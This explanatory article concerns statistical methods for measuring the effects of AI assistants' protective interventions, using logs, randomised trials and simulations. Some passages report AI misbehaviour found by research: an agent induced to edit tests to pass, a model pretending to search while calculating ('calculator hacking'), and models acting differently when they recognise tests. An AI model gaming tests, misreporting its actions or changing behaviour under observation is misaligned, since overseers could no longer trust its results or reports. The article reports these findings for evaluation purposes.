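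A fairly weak hidden reason for intervening could explain the whole benefit. It would be enough if the assistant intervened with 45% of the users who would have managed alone and 36% of those who would not. For comparison, the recorded risk class raises the odds of an intervention in a high-risk conversation to about 74 times the average.

Confounding could bias the estimate in either direction. If the assistant responds to signs of trouble that the log doesn't record, it will intervene more with people who would not have managed alone, so the true effect would be above +10. But the true effect could also be below +10, for example if people who describe their problems clearly get more referrals and also cope better.

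Dorn and Guo find the narrowest range that a given $\Lambda$ allows. An earlier method gave ranges that were too wide because it allowed hidden propensities that contradicted the recorded frequency of treatment. A company choosing between policies can also compare their worst-case results, an approach that *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) develops further.

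The analyst can't determine the right value of $\Lambda$ from the log, and a few unusual conversations can make it very large. For the 49 misclassified interventions, the hidden risk raises the propensity from 0.1% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. With a $\Lambda$ that large, the effect over all conversations could be anywhere from about −89 to +11 points. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) notes the criticism that such models are too pessimistic and proposes limiting the average size of the hidden influence instead of its maximum. The analyst still has to choose that limit using knowledge from outside the log.

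### Checking logs against advertising experiments

Advertising research gives some idea of how large hidden confounding can be, because companies have run many experiments whose results can be compared with estimates from logs. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 Facebook experiments, each of which randomly assigned some users to a control group that never saw a particular advertisement.

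The researchers then pretended that the control group didn't exist. They compared users who had seen the advertisement with other eligible users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. One method matched users with similar propensities. The other, double machine learning, was a cross-fitted doubly robust estimator. The table shows the median increase in each kind of outcome, relative to what would have happened without the advertisement:

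| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results in about three quarters of 1,673 comparisons. Adjustment usually brought the estimates closer to those results, but seldom close enough. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook chooses advertisements through auctions that use constantly updated predictions about each user. Platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction, so the 5,000 characteristics did not include everything that determined who saw the advertisement.

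A log that contains an assistant's transcripts but not the model's exact input has the same weakness as Facebook's data, even if user statistics are added. The error may be in the opposite direction, though, because advertising systems target likely buyers, while assistants intervene with people in trouble.

The same researchers later used experiments to correct estimates for campaigns without a control group. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 experiments to predict a campaign's effect from features such as its budget and click rate. On campaigns not used in training, the model explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual measure, which credits the last advertisement clicked.

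A company with many kinds of intervention might try something similar, but it would need a lot of experiments. Trained on only 50, the model explained 37% of the variation. It also did considerably worse on years missing from its training data, which is a concern for assistants that change every few months.

### Finding the interventions

Even if nothing is hidden, someone has to determine which of the 100,000 replies were interventions. Suppose a language model does the labelling. It finds 95% of real interventions and wrongly labels 1% of other replies as interventions, which sounds accurate:

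| | Real interventions found | Other replies labelled as interventions | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 760 | 12 | 98% |
| Ordinary | 93 | 979 | 9% |
| All | 853 | 991 | 46% |

Most of the errors are in ordinary conversations because such conversations are so common. Even if the errors occur at random, the estimated effect in ordinary conversations shrinks from −2 points to −0.2, because nine in ten of the interventions labeled there did not happen. The estimated effect over all conversations is then about zero instead of −1.8. Its standard error falls from 3.2 points to about 0.9 because the log now seems to contain over 1,000 ordinary conversations with an intervention.

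Iannelli and Ai used a small language model to tell recommendations from passing mentions of a brand, and checked its labels against those of a stronger model. The two agreed on 90% of mentions, but the small model gave the label "recommendation" to 5% of the mentions that the stronger one labeled neutral, and to only three quarters of those that the stronger one labeled recommendations. If the stronger model labeled one mention in ten a recommendation, it would label nearly two in five of the small model's "recommendations" neutral. Iannelli and Ai argue that such errors make the two kinds of mention look more alike than they are. That is plausible if the errors are random, but no person checked the labels, and the two models may share some mistakes.

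#### Correcting the labels by hand

A hand-labelled sample makes it possible to estimate the labelling model's error rates and correct for them. If the model finds a share $s$ of real interventions and wrongly labels a share $f$ of other replies, and if it labels a share $q$ of all replies as interventions, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In ordinary conversations $q$ is 1.094%, so $p=(1.094-1)/(95-1)=0.1\%$, which is correct. But the result depends on the small difference between $q$ and $f$. If the analyst estimated $f$ from 2,000 hand-labelled replies, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.22 percentage points, more than twice $p$.

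The outcomes can be corrected in a similar way, but the results are imprecise. Only 9% of the labelled ordinary conversations contain a real intervention, so the correction multiplies any chance variation in their overall success rate by more than 11. Even if the error rates were known, the corrected success rate after an intervention would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

It is better to read all 1,072 ordinary conversations that the model labelled as interventions and keep the 93 that contain real interventions. This gives a standard error of 3.4 points, almost as low as with perfect labels. Reading a random quarter of the 1,072 and giving each a weight of four would also avoid bias, but would leave only about 23 real interventions and double the standard error.

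The model would still miss about five interventions in ordinary conversations and 40 in high-risk ones. If it misses them at random, the estimate will change little, but if it mostly misses gentle interventions, the estimate will mainly reflect the effect of blunt ones.

Outcome labels need the same care. Suppose a model judges from the transcript whether a problem was resolved. After an intervention, it mislabels a fifth of the unresolved high-risk problems as resolved because users politely promise to call the helpline. This raises the apparent resolution rate from 50% to 60%. If the model makes no such mistakes in conversations without an intervention, the estimated effect doubles from +10 to +20 points. Researchers therefore have to use the hand-labelled sample to measure the error rate separately for conversations with and without an intervention.

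### Ratings from some users

Asking users avoids guessing from transcripts, but most don't answer. Only 29% of the crisis counselling conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied received a rating, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The share of all clients who found the conversation helpful could therefore be anywhere from 25%, if nobody else did, to 96%, if everyone else did.

Missing ratings distort a comparison less if the intervention doesn't affect who responds. Suppose that in the example's high-risk conversations, 30% of users who resolved their problem leave a rating but only 15% of the others do. The resolution rate among rated conversations would then be 67% with an intervention and 57% without, when the true rates are 50% and 40%. Both are about 17 points too high, but the difference is still close to 10 points.

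Now suppose that the lower response rate applies only to users whom an intervention didn't help, because they are too annoyed to reply, while 30% of all other users leave a rating. The apparent rates are 67% with an intervention and 40% without one, so the estimated effect is +27 points. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the estimated chance that the user would leave one can't fix this if the estimate uses only the conversation before the intervention, because whether users respond depends on the outcome. A company could instead contact a random sample of users who left no rating and make a real effort to get answers.

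Zhang and colleagues found that counsellors who received more ratings did not tend to receive better ones. This makes comparisons between counsellors somewhat more trustworthy, but we still don't know what the 71% who gave no rating thought.

### Users who leave after a warning

A warning may also end the conversation, which isn't always a bad sign. In the counselling logs, 28% of conversations ended because the person stopped replying, and Zhang and colleagues mention that the reason can be as trivial as a low phone battery.

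Suppose that 300 of the 800 users in high-risk conversations with an intervention leave straight after it, and that 200 of the 1,200 users without one leave at the same point. Among those who stay, 300 of 500 resolve their problem with an intervention and 450 of 1,000 without. In truth, 100 of the 300 and 30 of the 200 who left also resolve theirs, so the totals match the original table and the effect is +10 points. The log doesn't contain the outcomes of those who left, and the estimate depends on how the analyst treats them:

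| Treatment of users who left | Resolved with intervention | Resolved without | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Count them as unresolved | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Count them as resolved | 75% | 54% | +21 points |

Dropping those who left distorts the comparison in the same way as adjusting for a conversation's length. If the analyst assumes nothing about them, the effect could be anywhere from −17 to +38 points.

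Outcomes measured outside the conversation would narrow this range. Iannelli and Ai's browsing records show what people did next whether or not they kept talking to the assistant. But the records don't include activity in apps or phone calls, and a phone call is the most important outcome for a crisis referral. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that linking conversations to people's other activity is more intrusive than keeping either record alone. Users in a crisis may be the least willing to agree to it.

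## Randomising interventions

A company that runs an assistant can randomise interventions itself instead of relying on chance variation in its logs. It can define in advance the moments when an intervention would make sense, then randomly decide at each one whether the assistant intervenes. Health researchers developed this design, the *micro-randomised trial*, for mobile programmes that prompt people repeatedly.

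When a company randomises an intervention, it sets the propensity, so nobody has to reconstruct it from the model or the log. Overlap holds, and unlogged factors cannot influence which conversations receive the intervention. Randomising does not remove errors in the outcomes, such as those that arise when annoyed users leave without giving a rating.

Eligibility has to depend only on what happened before the draw, and the analyst should compare moments by their random assignment, even where the assistant did something else. Suppose that in the example's high-risk conversations the model writes a referral in a fifth of the cases assigned to have none. The comparison group would then resolve 42% of its problems instead of 40%, and the measured effect would be 8 points instead of 10. This is the correct effect of assigning a referral, but it understates the effect of the referral itself.

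### How many conversations a trial needs

If the assistant in the running example intervened in a random half of all conversations, users would resolve 87.24% of problems with an intervention and 89.0% without. For 80% power to detect the difference of −1.76 points, the trial needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times2\times(0.111+0.098)}{0.0176^2}\approx10{,}600$$

conversations, compared with 2.6 million logged ones. Adjusting for the risk class reduces this slightly.

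The odds don't have to be even. The next table leaves high-risk conversations at their present 40% and varies only the chance of an intervention in ordinary ones:

| Chance of an intervention in ordinary conversations | Conversations needed | Ordinary users who receive one | Problems left unresolved as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 265,000 | 2,590 | 52 |
| 10% | 29,000 | 2,860 | 57 |
| 50% | 10,200 | 5,010 | 100 |

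At any probability of intervening up to about 10%, the trial needs nearly the same number of interventions, because data on outcomes after an intervention are scarce. If an assistant has many conversations, a trial at 10% can therefore reach the same precision as one at 50% while exposing little more than half as many people to a possibly harmful intervention. Intervening at 50% makes sense mainly when conversations are few or the answer is urgent.

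A randomised trial must be large to estimate effects precisely in rare situations. A trial of 10,600 conversations would include only about 210 high-risk ones, and the estimated effect among them would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. Detecting the benefit of 10 points with 80% power would take a trial of about 38,000 conversations.

### Choosing the probabilities

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities give the most accurate estimate of a target policy's value. They have in mind a streaming service that recommends songs or podcasts. A designer who knows nothing about the target policy or the outcomes should give every action the same chance, which protects best against the worst case. One who knows only the target policy should simply run it. If the designer also knows the average outcome $m(x,a)$ of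 each action, the best logging policy is

$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{m(x,a)}.$$

When there are several candidate policies, the designer replaces $\pi(a\mid x)$ with its root mean square over the candidates. Suppose a company is choosing between intervening in every high-risk conversation and intervening in none, and would leave ordinary conversations alone either way. The formula then gives an intervention probability of 53% in high-risk conversations and zero in ordinary ones. Neither policy would intervene in an ordinary conversation, so randomising there would not help the company choose between them.

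The square root favours actions that usually succeed, but part of this preference is an artefact of coding success as 1 and failure as 0. In one of their examples, two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and the target policy takes the better one 90% of the time. The formula gives the better action a logging probability of 96%. If the company coded failure as 1 and success as 0, that probability would be 75%, although the records would contain the same information. The coding matters because the formula assumes weighting without self-normalisation, in which an outcome of zero adds nothing to the estimate however large its weight.

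In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, 1,000 observations under a well-chosen logging policy were as informative as 100,000 under a uniform one. The simulation had 10,000 possible recommendations, of which the target policy used ten. With only two actions, even odds already keep every weight at 2 or below, so there is much less to gain from choosing a better logging policy. Their formula is also for estimating the value of one policy. To estimate the difference between intervening and not intervening, the usual rule is to divide conversations between the two actions in proportion to the standard deviation of the outcome under each, which gives 52% in the example's ordinary conversations.

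### Where randomising is acceptable

Each draw also determines whether a person receives the intervention. In the running example, the log already shows a benefit of 10 points in high-risk conversations, with a standard error of 2.3, so a company could hardly justify a trial that withholds the intervention from half of these users. Where the law requires a referral, as in California, such a trial would also be illegal.

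In the example, however, chance already determines which 40% of high-risk users receive the intervention. A recorded random draw with the same probability would leave every user's prospects unchanged and make the log far more useful. But once the company has learned that the intervention helps, it has no good reason to keep the probability at 40%.

Adding an intervention where the assistant would normally stay silent is easier to defend, especially when the worst likely result is that the user is irritated and their spreadsheet stays unfixed. It can still do harm, since someone who receives an unneeded crisis referral may feel judged and stop talking. The company can limit the harm by monitoring results as they arrive and stopping the experiment early, and the confidence sequences described earlier are well suited to this.

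Often a trial can give everyone the intervention and vary something else:

- **Wording.** If users resolve 60% of high-risk problems after a gentle intervention and 40% after a stern one, about 190 interventions are enough to detect the difference. A difference of 5 points would take about 3,100, nearly four times as many as the log contains for high-risk users.
- **Timing.** A correction can come early or late in a student's reasoning. Similarly, after a user declines a referral, the assistant can repeat the offer at once or a few turns later.
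- **Borderline cases.** If a trigger fires above a risk score of 0.5, the company can randomise between 0.4 and 0.6, where its own experts would disagree about whether to intervene. The result needs no assumption that outcomes change smoothly around the threshold, though it still describes only borderline users.

None of these trials measures what would happen to high-risk users without any referral. For the most serious situations, a company may have to accept that it will never know this precisely.

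Setting a minimum average outcome is a poor way to protect the people in a trial. Douglas and colleagues describe research on "safe" logging policies, which must achieve at least a fixed share of the average outcome under a baseline policy. Withdrawing the intervention from everyone in the example would lower the average by only 0.08 points, so it would pass almost any such test. A useful limit would apply to each risk class separately.

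Consent is harder to get at scale. Ozolcer and Bae had approval from an ethics board and informed consent from all seven users of their health coach. A company with millions of users will probably rely on its terms of service, which few people read. That may be enough for a trial of two polite wordings, but it seems inadequate for one that changes whether people in distress are told about a crisis line.

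### Many draws in one run

When an assistant has several chances to intervene, randomising each of them at even odds produces many more useful sequences than an ordinary log contains. With five decisions, one conversation in 32 has an intervention at every decision, or about 3,100 in 100,000. The earlier log, with a 2% intervention rate, almost certainly had none. With 20 decisions, the share falls to about one in a million, so the analyst again needs a model.

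*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) develops such methods for AI agents that work with software. In most of its experiments, the intervention is a review by a stronger model before the agent carries out an action such as cancelling an order. The stronger model may approve the proposed action, replace it or, in the shop experiment, ask the customer a question. A fair coin determines whether each proposal gets a review.

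They define three effects. The first two are *blips*, a statistical term for the effect of a single decision on the final outcome:

$$b(h;\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_t(1;\pi)-Y_t(0;\pi)\mid H_t=h\bigr].$$

Here $Y_t(a;\pi)$ is the final outcome if the system takes action $a$ at decision $t$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. In the *blip with randomised continuation*, coin flips determine whether each later review happens. In the *blip with no-treatment continuation*, there are no later reviews. The *policy gain* compares a rule for the whole run, such as reviewing every order cancellation, with never reviewing anything.

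A hypothetical example shows how far these can differ. Suppose an agent proposes two actions per run and succeeds in 60% of runs without a review, but in 70% if the reviewer checks either action or both. With randomised continuation, the average blip is 5 points, because half the time the other review makes this one redundant. With no-treatment continuation, the first review adds 10 points, but the second adds only 5 because half the time the first action has already been reviewed, so the average is 7.5. Reviewing both actions gains 10 points over reviewing neither.

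Earlier interventions may matter even more in conversations with people. Fresh and Shin point out that what people write can change their own later attitudes. Answering a first warning angrily may therefore make a user more resistant to the second.

#### The estimators

Sawarni and colleagues estimate the blip with randomised continuation using the cross-fitted doubly robust estimator, then average the results over a group of decisions. Every propensity is exactly one half, so a bad outcome model reduces precision but does not cause bias. All decisions in one run share a final outcome, so they treat the run as the unit of observation when computing standard errors.

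The other two effects concern sequences that few runs follow, so Sawarni and colleagues assume the blip has the form $b(h;\pi)=f(h)^\top\beta$, where $f(h)$ is a list of features of the history. This is a *structural nested mean model*, fitted by *g-estimation*. For a simulated shop, the 24 features include the tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call failed.

The analyst estimates the effect of a review at each decision, working backwards from the last. No later review can affect the outcome after the last decision, so comparing runs with and without a review there gives its effect directly. The analyst subtracts that effect from the outcome of every run that had the last review, which gives an estimate of how the run would have ended without it. The analyst then uses these adjusted outcomes to do the same for the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the first.

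To get the value of a whole policy, the analyst corrects each run's outcome wherever the coin and the policy disagreed:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y+\sum_t\bigl(\pi(1\mid H_t)-A_t\bigr)\,b(H_t;\pi)\Bigr].$$

In the invented case, 67.5% of the randomised runs succeed. Half of the runs had a first review, which raises the success rate by 10 percentage points when no second review follows. Half had a second review, which raises it by 5 points on average. Subtracting half of each effect gives $67.5-5-2.5=60\%$, the correct success rate without reviews.

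#### What the reviews achieved

The shop experiment used τ-bench Retail, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. With the small model GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviews raised the success rate both for actions that only read data and for actions that changed it. Among individual tools, the effect was clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items, but the interval for changing payments included zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect for reading actions was close to zero, but reviewing calls that looked up account details helped.

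Sawarni and colleagues then checked their model against direct experiments. They used the model to estimate the gains of nine review policies from 2,280 randomised runs, and separately ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each policy. The estimated gain was positive for all nine policies under both methods. Eight of the nine direct estimates fell within their model's intervals, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for every policy.

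This is encouraging, because one set of randomised runs replaced more than 4,000 direct ones and can evaluate further policies without new runs. But the check could easily miss a bias of 2 or 3 points in the model, because with 456 runs the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is already almost 5 points either way.

A second experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools. Reviews of time and calculation tools raised the score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviews of one tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues reported effects for 49 groups of tools without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of those intervals would exclude zero on average, so the timestamp result justifies only a follow-up trial.

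The intervals were widest for tools the agent seldom used. For a tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, they ranged from substantial harm to substantial benefit. Randomising at every call doesn't give precise estimates when there are few calls, just as a trial of 10,600 conversations provides little information about the few that are high-risk.

The third experiment tested an attack. After a failed attempt at a programming problem, a Qwen3.5 Flash agent randomly received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The bad advice increased detected violations by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests were passing, but by only 0.3 points when fewer than half were. Randomising an equivalent message to distressed users would be unethical, but it can be done in a simulated environment.

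Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their second and third effects depend on the assumed form of the blip, and that they chose the features by hand. The agents were also fairly small models, on tests that the best models may find easy. The most relevant limitation for chat assistants is that a tool call is unmistakable, while many useful moments to intervene have to be recognised from the meaning of the text, such as when an agent sounds overconfident or contradicts itself.

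Finding such moments requires a detector, probably another language model. Its mistakes would do less damage than the labelling errors discussed earlier, provided it runs before the draw and doesn't change during the trial. If half of the flagged moments were false alarms, the trial would still correctly measure the effect of intervening whenever this detector flags a moment, but it would provide no information about the moments the detector missed.

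### Predicting failure and preventing it

A company might train a model to recognise when a conversation or task is going wrong, hoping to avoid running a trial. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a small "critic" model that predicts whether an agent will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic's overall AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing case a higher risk than a successful one 94% of the time.

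On a set of research questions called HotPotQA, the interventions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 by 26 points, from 64% to 38%. The critic's somewhat lower accuracy for this agent, an AUROC of 0.90, can't explain such a large loss. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer.

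The result follows from simple accounting. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without interventions, $r$ the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate is $1-p$ without interventions and $pr+(1-p)(1-d)$ with them, so

$$\text{change in success}=pr-(1-p)d.$$

This is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. A critic's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect $r$ and $d$ by changing when the system intervenes. Both also depend on how the agent reacts to being interrupted. With one agent, Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the critic's interventions, 49% with random interventions at the same frequency, and 57% with none.

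Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three numbers in a small pilot. On 50 household tasks from a simulation called ALFWorld, they found $p=0.89$, $r=0.12$ and $d=0.56$. Interventions help if the failure rate exceeds $0.56/0.68=82\%$, and here it does. The predicted change is

$$0.89\times0.12-0.11\times0.56\approx+4.5\ \text{points},$$

close to the 4.7 that the pilot measured before rounding. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best of four versions gained 2.8 points.

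The pilot found the right direction of effect, but its evidence was weak. If each task ran three times, these percentages correspond to about 16 rescued runs and 9 spoiled ones. A split at least that uneven would occur almost a quarter of the time if the intervention had no effect. Fifty tasks may be enough to detect a 26-point loss, but not to confirm a 3-point gain.

The rates $r$ and $d$ are also harder to interpret than their difference. If an agent succeeds in a random 60% of runs and interventions have no effect, it would still appear to have $r=0.6$ and $d=0.4$. With people, nobody can observe the same conversation twice. A trial in the example's high-risk conversations would show that success rises from 40% to 50%, but the intervention could have rescued 10% of users and harmed none, or rescued 30% and harmed 20%.

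Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, trained a monitor on completed runs labelled by whether they had needed an intervention. The monitor saved 34% of a coding agent's tokens by stopping runs that seemed likely to fail. These labels are enough for deciding when to stop a run, because the effect of stopping a run that would fail is obvious. A company that wants to warn or correct also needs to know whether the warning or correction would have worked.

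### Trying every alternative

Researchers can restart software from the same saved state and try a different action each time, which they cannot do in a trial with people. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved the state of the ToolSandbox phone at 1,036 decision points and made a copy for each kind of action available there. The agent could ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They forced each action for one turn, then let the agent finish on its own. This *branching* produced 3,115 outcomes, about three for each decision point.

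Branching records what happens under every alternative from the same starting point, so differences between tasks or users can't distort the comparison. However, Liu and colleagues ran each branch only once. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, with independent results. If each is run once, the worse action will do better 20% of the time, the better one will do better 30% of the time, and they will tie the other 50%. Averages over many decision points remain informative, but labels for individual points are unreliable if outcomes vary this much.

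The outcomes also come from forcing a single action and then letting the agent behave normally. Liu and colleagues used them to train a controller to direct the agent, but repeated interventions took the agent into situations the data didn't cover. They therefore made the controller hand back control after it chose the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller raised the test's overall score by up to 0.0575.

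The user in each branch was also simulated, so branching has the same weaknesses as simulated users when it is used to study an assistant that warns or refers people. Branching gives more convincing evidence about interventions whose effects depend mainly on software, such as checking a command before an agent runs it.

### Randomising whole sessions

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for real users, randomises on a much larger scale. Its Agent Arena assigns a random model to each session in which someone asks an agent to write code, do research or prepare documents. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. The company estimates each model's effect using self-normalised weights, counts recent sessions more heavily, and compares the result with the average over a fixed mixture of models.

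At launch, the ranking combined five measures: whether users marked a task as successful, whether they praised more than they complained, whether they accepted the agent's response to a correction, how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

Because the draw happens once per session, the result can't show whether a particular warning helped. The same design could randomise other parts of the system, and Arena plans to extend it to tools and system prompts. A company could use it to compare an instruction to warn users often with one to warn them rarely.

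Randomisation protects two of the five measures less fully, because they are defined only in sessions where something has already gone wrong. Suppose one model fails only on hard commands, in 10% of sessions, and recovers quickly half the time. A second model has the same failures and recoveries on hard commands, but also fails on easy ones in a further 10% of sessions, always recovering quickly. The second model recovers quickly from 75% of its failures and the first from only 50%, even though the first does equally well on hard commands and better on easy ones. A trial of warnings would have the same problem if it measured only how users responded to a second warning, since the first warning affects who receives a second.

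## What safety claims the logs can support

A company can test some interventions in trials, but much of what companies publish about safety rests on logs and on tests of the assistant's replies. Such evidence may support a claim that the assistant does something at a given rate, that doing it helped the people concerned, that doing it more widely would help, or that it causes no serious harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and the invented log supplies much more for some than for others:

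| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the invented log provides |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant intervenes at a given rate | A representative sample and accurate labels | 40% of high-risk conversations, 0.1% of ordinary ones |
| Interventions helped where the assistant made them | Users' outcomes, and similar conversations without an intervention | A gain of 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 |
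| Intervening more widely would help | Outcomes of interventions in the kinds of conversation where the assistant now rarely makes them | A gain of 10 points in high-risk conversations, but no clear answer for ordinary ones |
| Interventions cause no serious harm | A reliable record of serious harm after a very large number of interventions, and a comparison group | Even with no recorded harm, a risk of 3% in ordinary conversations remains possible |

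### How often the assistant does something

An analyst can estimate a rate by drawing a random sample of conversations, labeling the replies and counting the labels. This requires a definition of what to count, but no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, reports that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate reply to them is. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation as a referral, including a suggestion to be near someone else. If they had counted only first replies that also asked whether the user was safe, their referral rate would have been about 73% instead of nearly 100%.

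Labelling errors are also a problem here, and they matter most when a behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

A log also records only the behaviour of the assistant that produced it, while a company about to release a new model wants to know how that model will behave. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for predicting this, called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, discard the rest, and have the new model write the next reply.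 Another model checks that single reply for unwanted behaviours, such as helping with self-harm or inventing facts. The share of replies showing a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the researchers apply the same checks to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts for 20 behaviours after its release but before they looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The sample excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic.

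OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). With behaviours that the challenging prompts don't cover included, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Its advantage came from five cases, three of which concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had produced a violation rate of zero for every model there, so they predicted no direction.

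The simulation had more difficulty beating the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence that it was more accurate overall ($p=0.66$). An earlier version of the test gave a more favourable result ($p=0.20$), but the researchers then found that they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

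The simulation did better on the behaviours that changed most. Its forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that large changes are the most important ones to predict. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Selecting behaviours that changed a lot also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

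Half of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate, but a few were far off. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They estimate that no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real system perfectly.

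The simulation was also wrong about a behaviour closer to protective interventions. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 12.6 for the previous model. A company relying on this forecast would have expected a small improvement, but the actual rate was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's.

An important advantage of saved conversations over invented tests is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the rate of a behaviour in a conventional test may not apply to real conversations.

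### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the company can run this method on its private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) therefore tested it on about 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and the rates of 19 unwanted behaviours in these replies were compared with the rates in OpenAI's own data. For the three newest models, the estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in OpenAI's data.

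In a similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those in the sample contain only one or two user messages. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours related to tools and longer tasks as for other behaviours. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, but when Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grading model, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

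An outside group could probably use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a new model adds a warning to a short medical answer. WildChat would be less suitable for studying a crisis that develops over a long conversation. Sheahan and Carroll also expected that people who agreed to share their chats might have used the service less for sensitive subjects, where many protective interventions occur.

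### From replies to effects on users

A simulation that accurately predicts an assistant's replies can estimate how often a target policy would intervene, $\mathbb{E}[\pi(1\mid X)]$, but not the effect of those interventions, because no user reads the simulated replies. The policy's value also depends on the outcomes $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, which the simulation does not produce.

Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that a new version of the assistant in the running example will intervene in 80% of high-risk conversations instead of 40%, which is 800 more interventions. Users will resolve 80 more problems if each added intervention raises the chance of resolution by 10 percentage points, and 80 fewer if each lowers it by the same amount. The simulation supplies the target policy's probabilities, but the simulated replies would be the same in both cases, so the analyst has to combine those probabilities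 with real outcomes from the log.

To claim that interventions helped where the assistant made them, the analyst needs to know how those users would have fared without one. This takes somewhat less than the full conditions for using a log. Every kind of conversation that received an intervention must also appear in the log without one, and hidden reasons for intervening must not be related to how users would have done without it:

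$$e(x)<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(0)\perp A\mid X.$$

To claim that intervening more widely would help, the analyst needs the reverse. The unknown quantity is now the outcome with an intervention in conversations that did not receive one, so the conditions are

$$e(x)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(1)\perp A\mid X.$$

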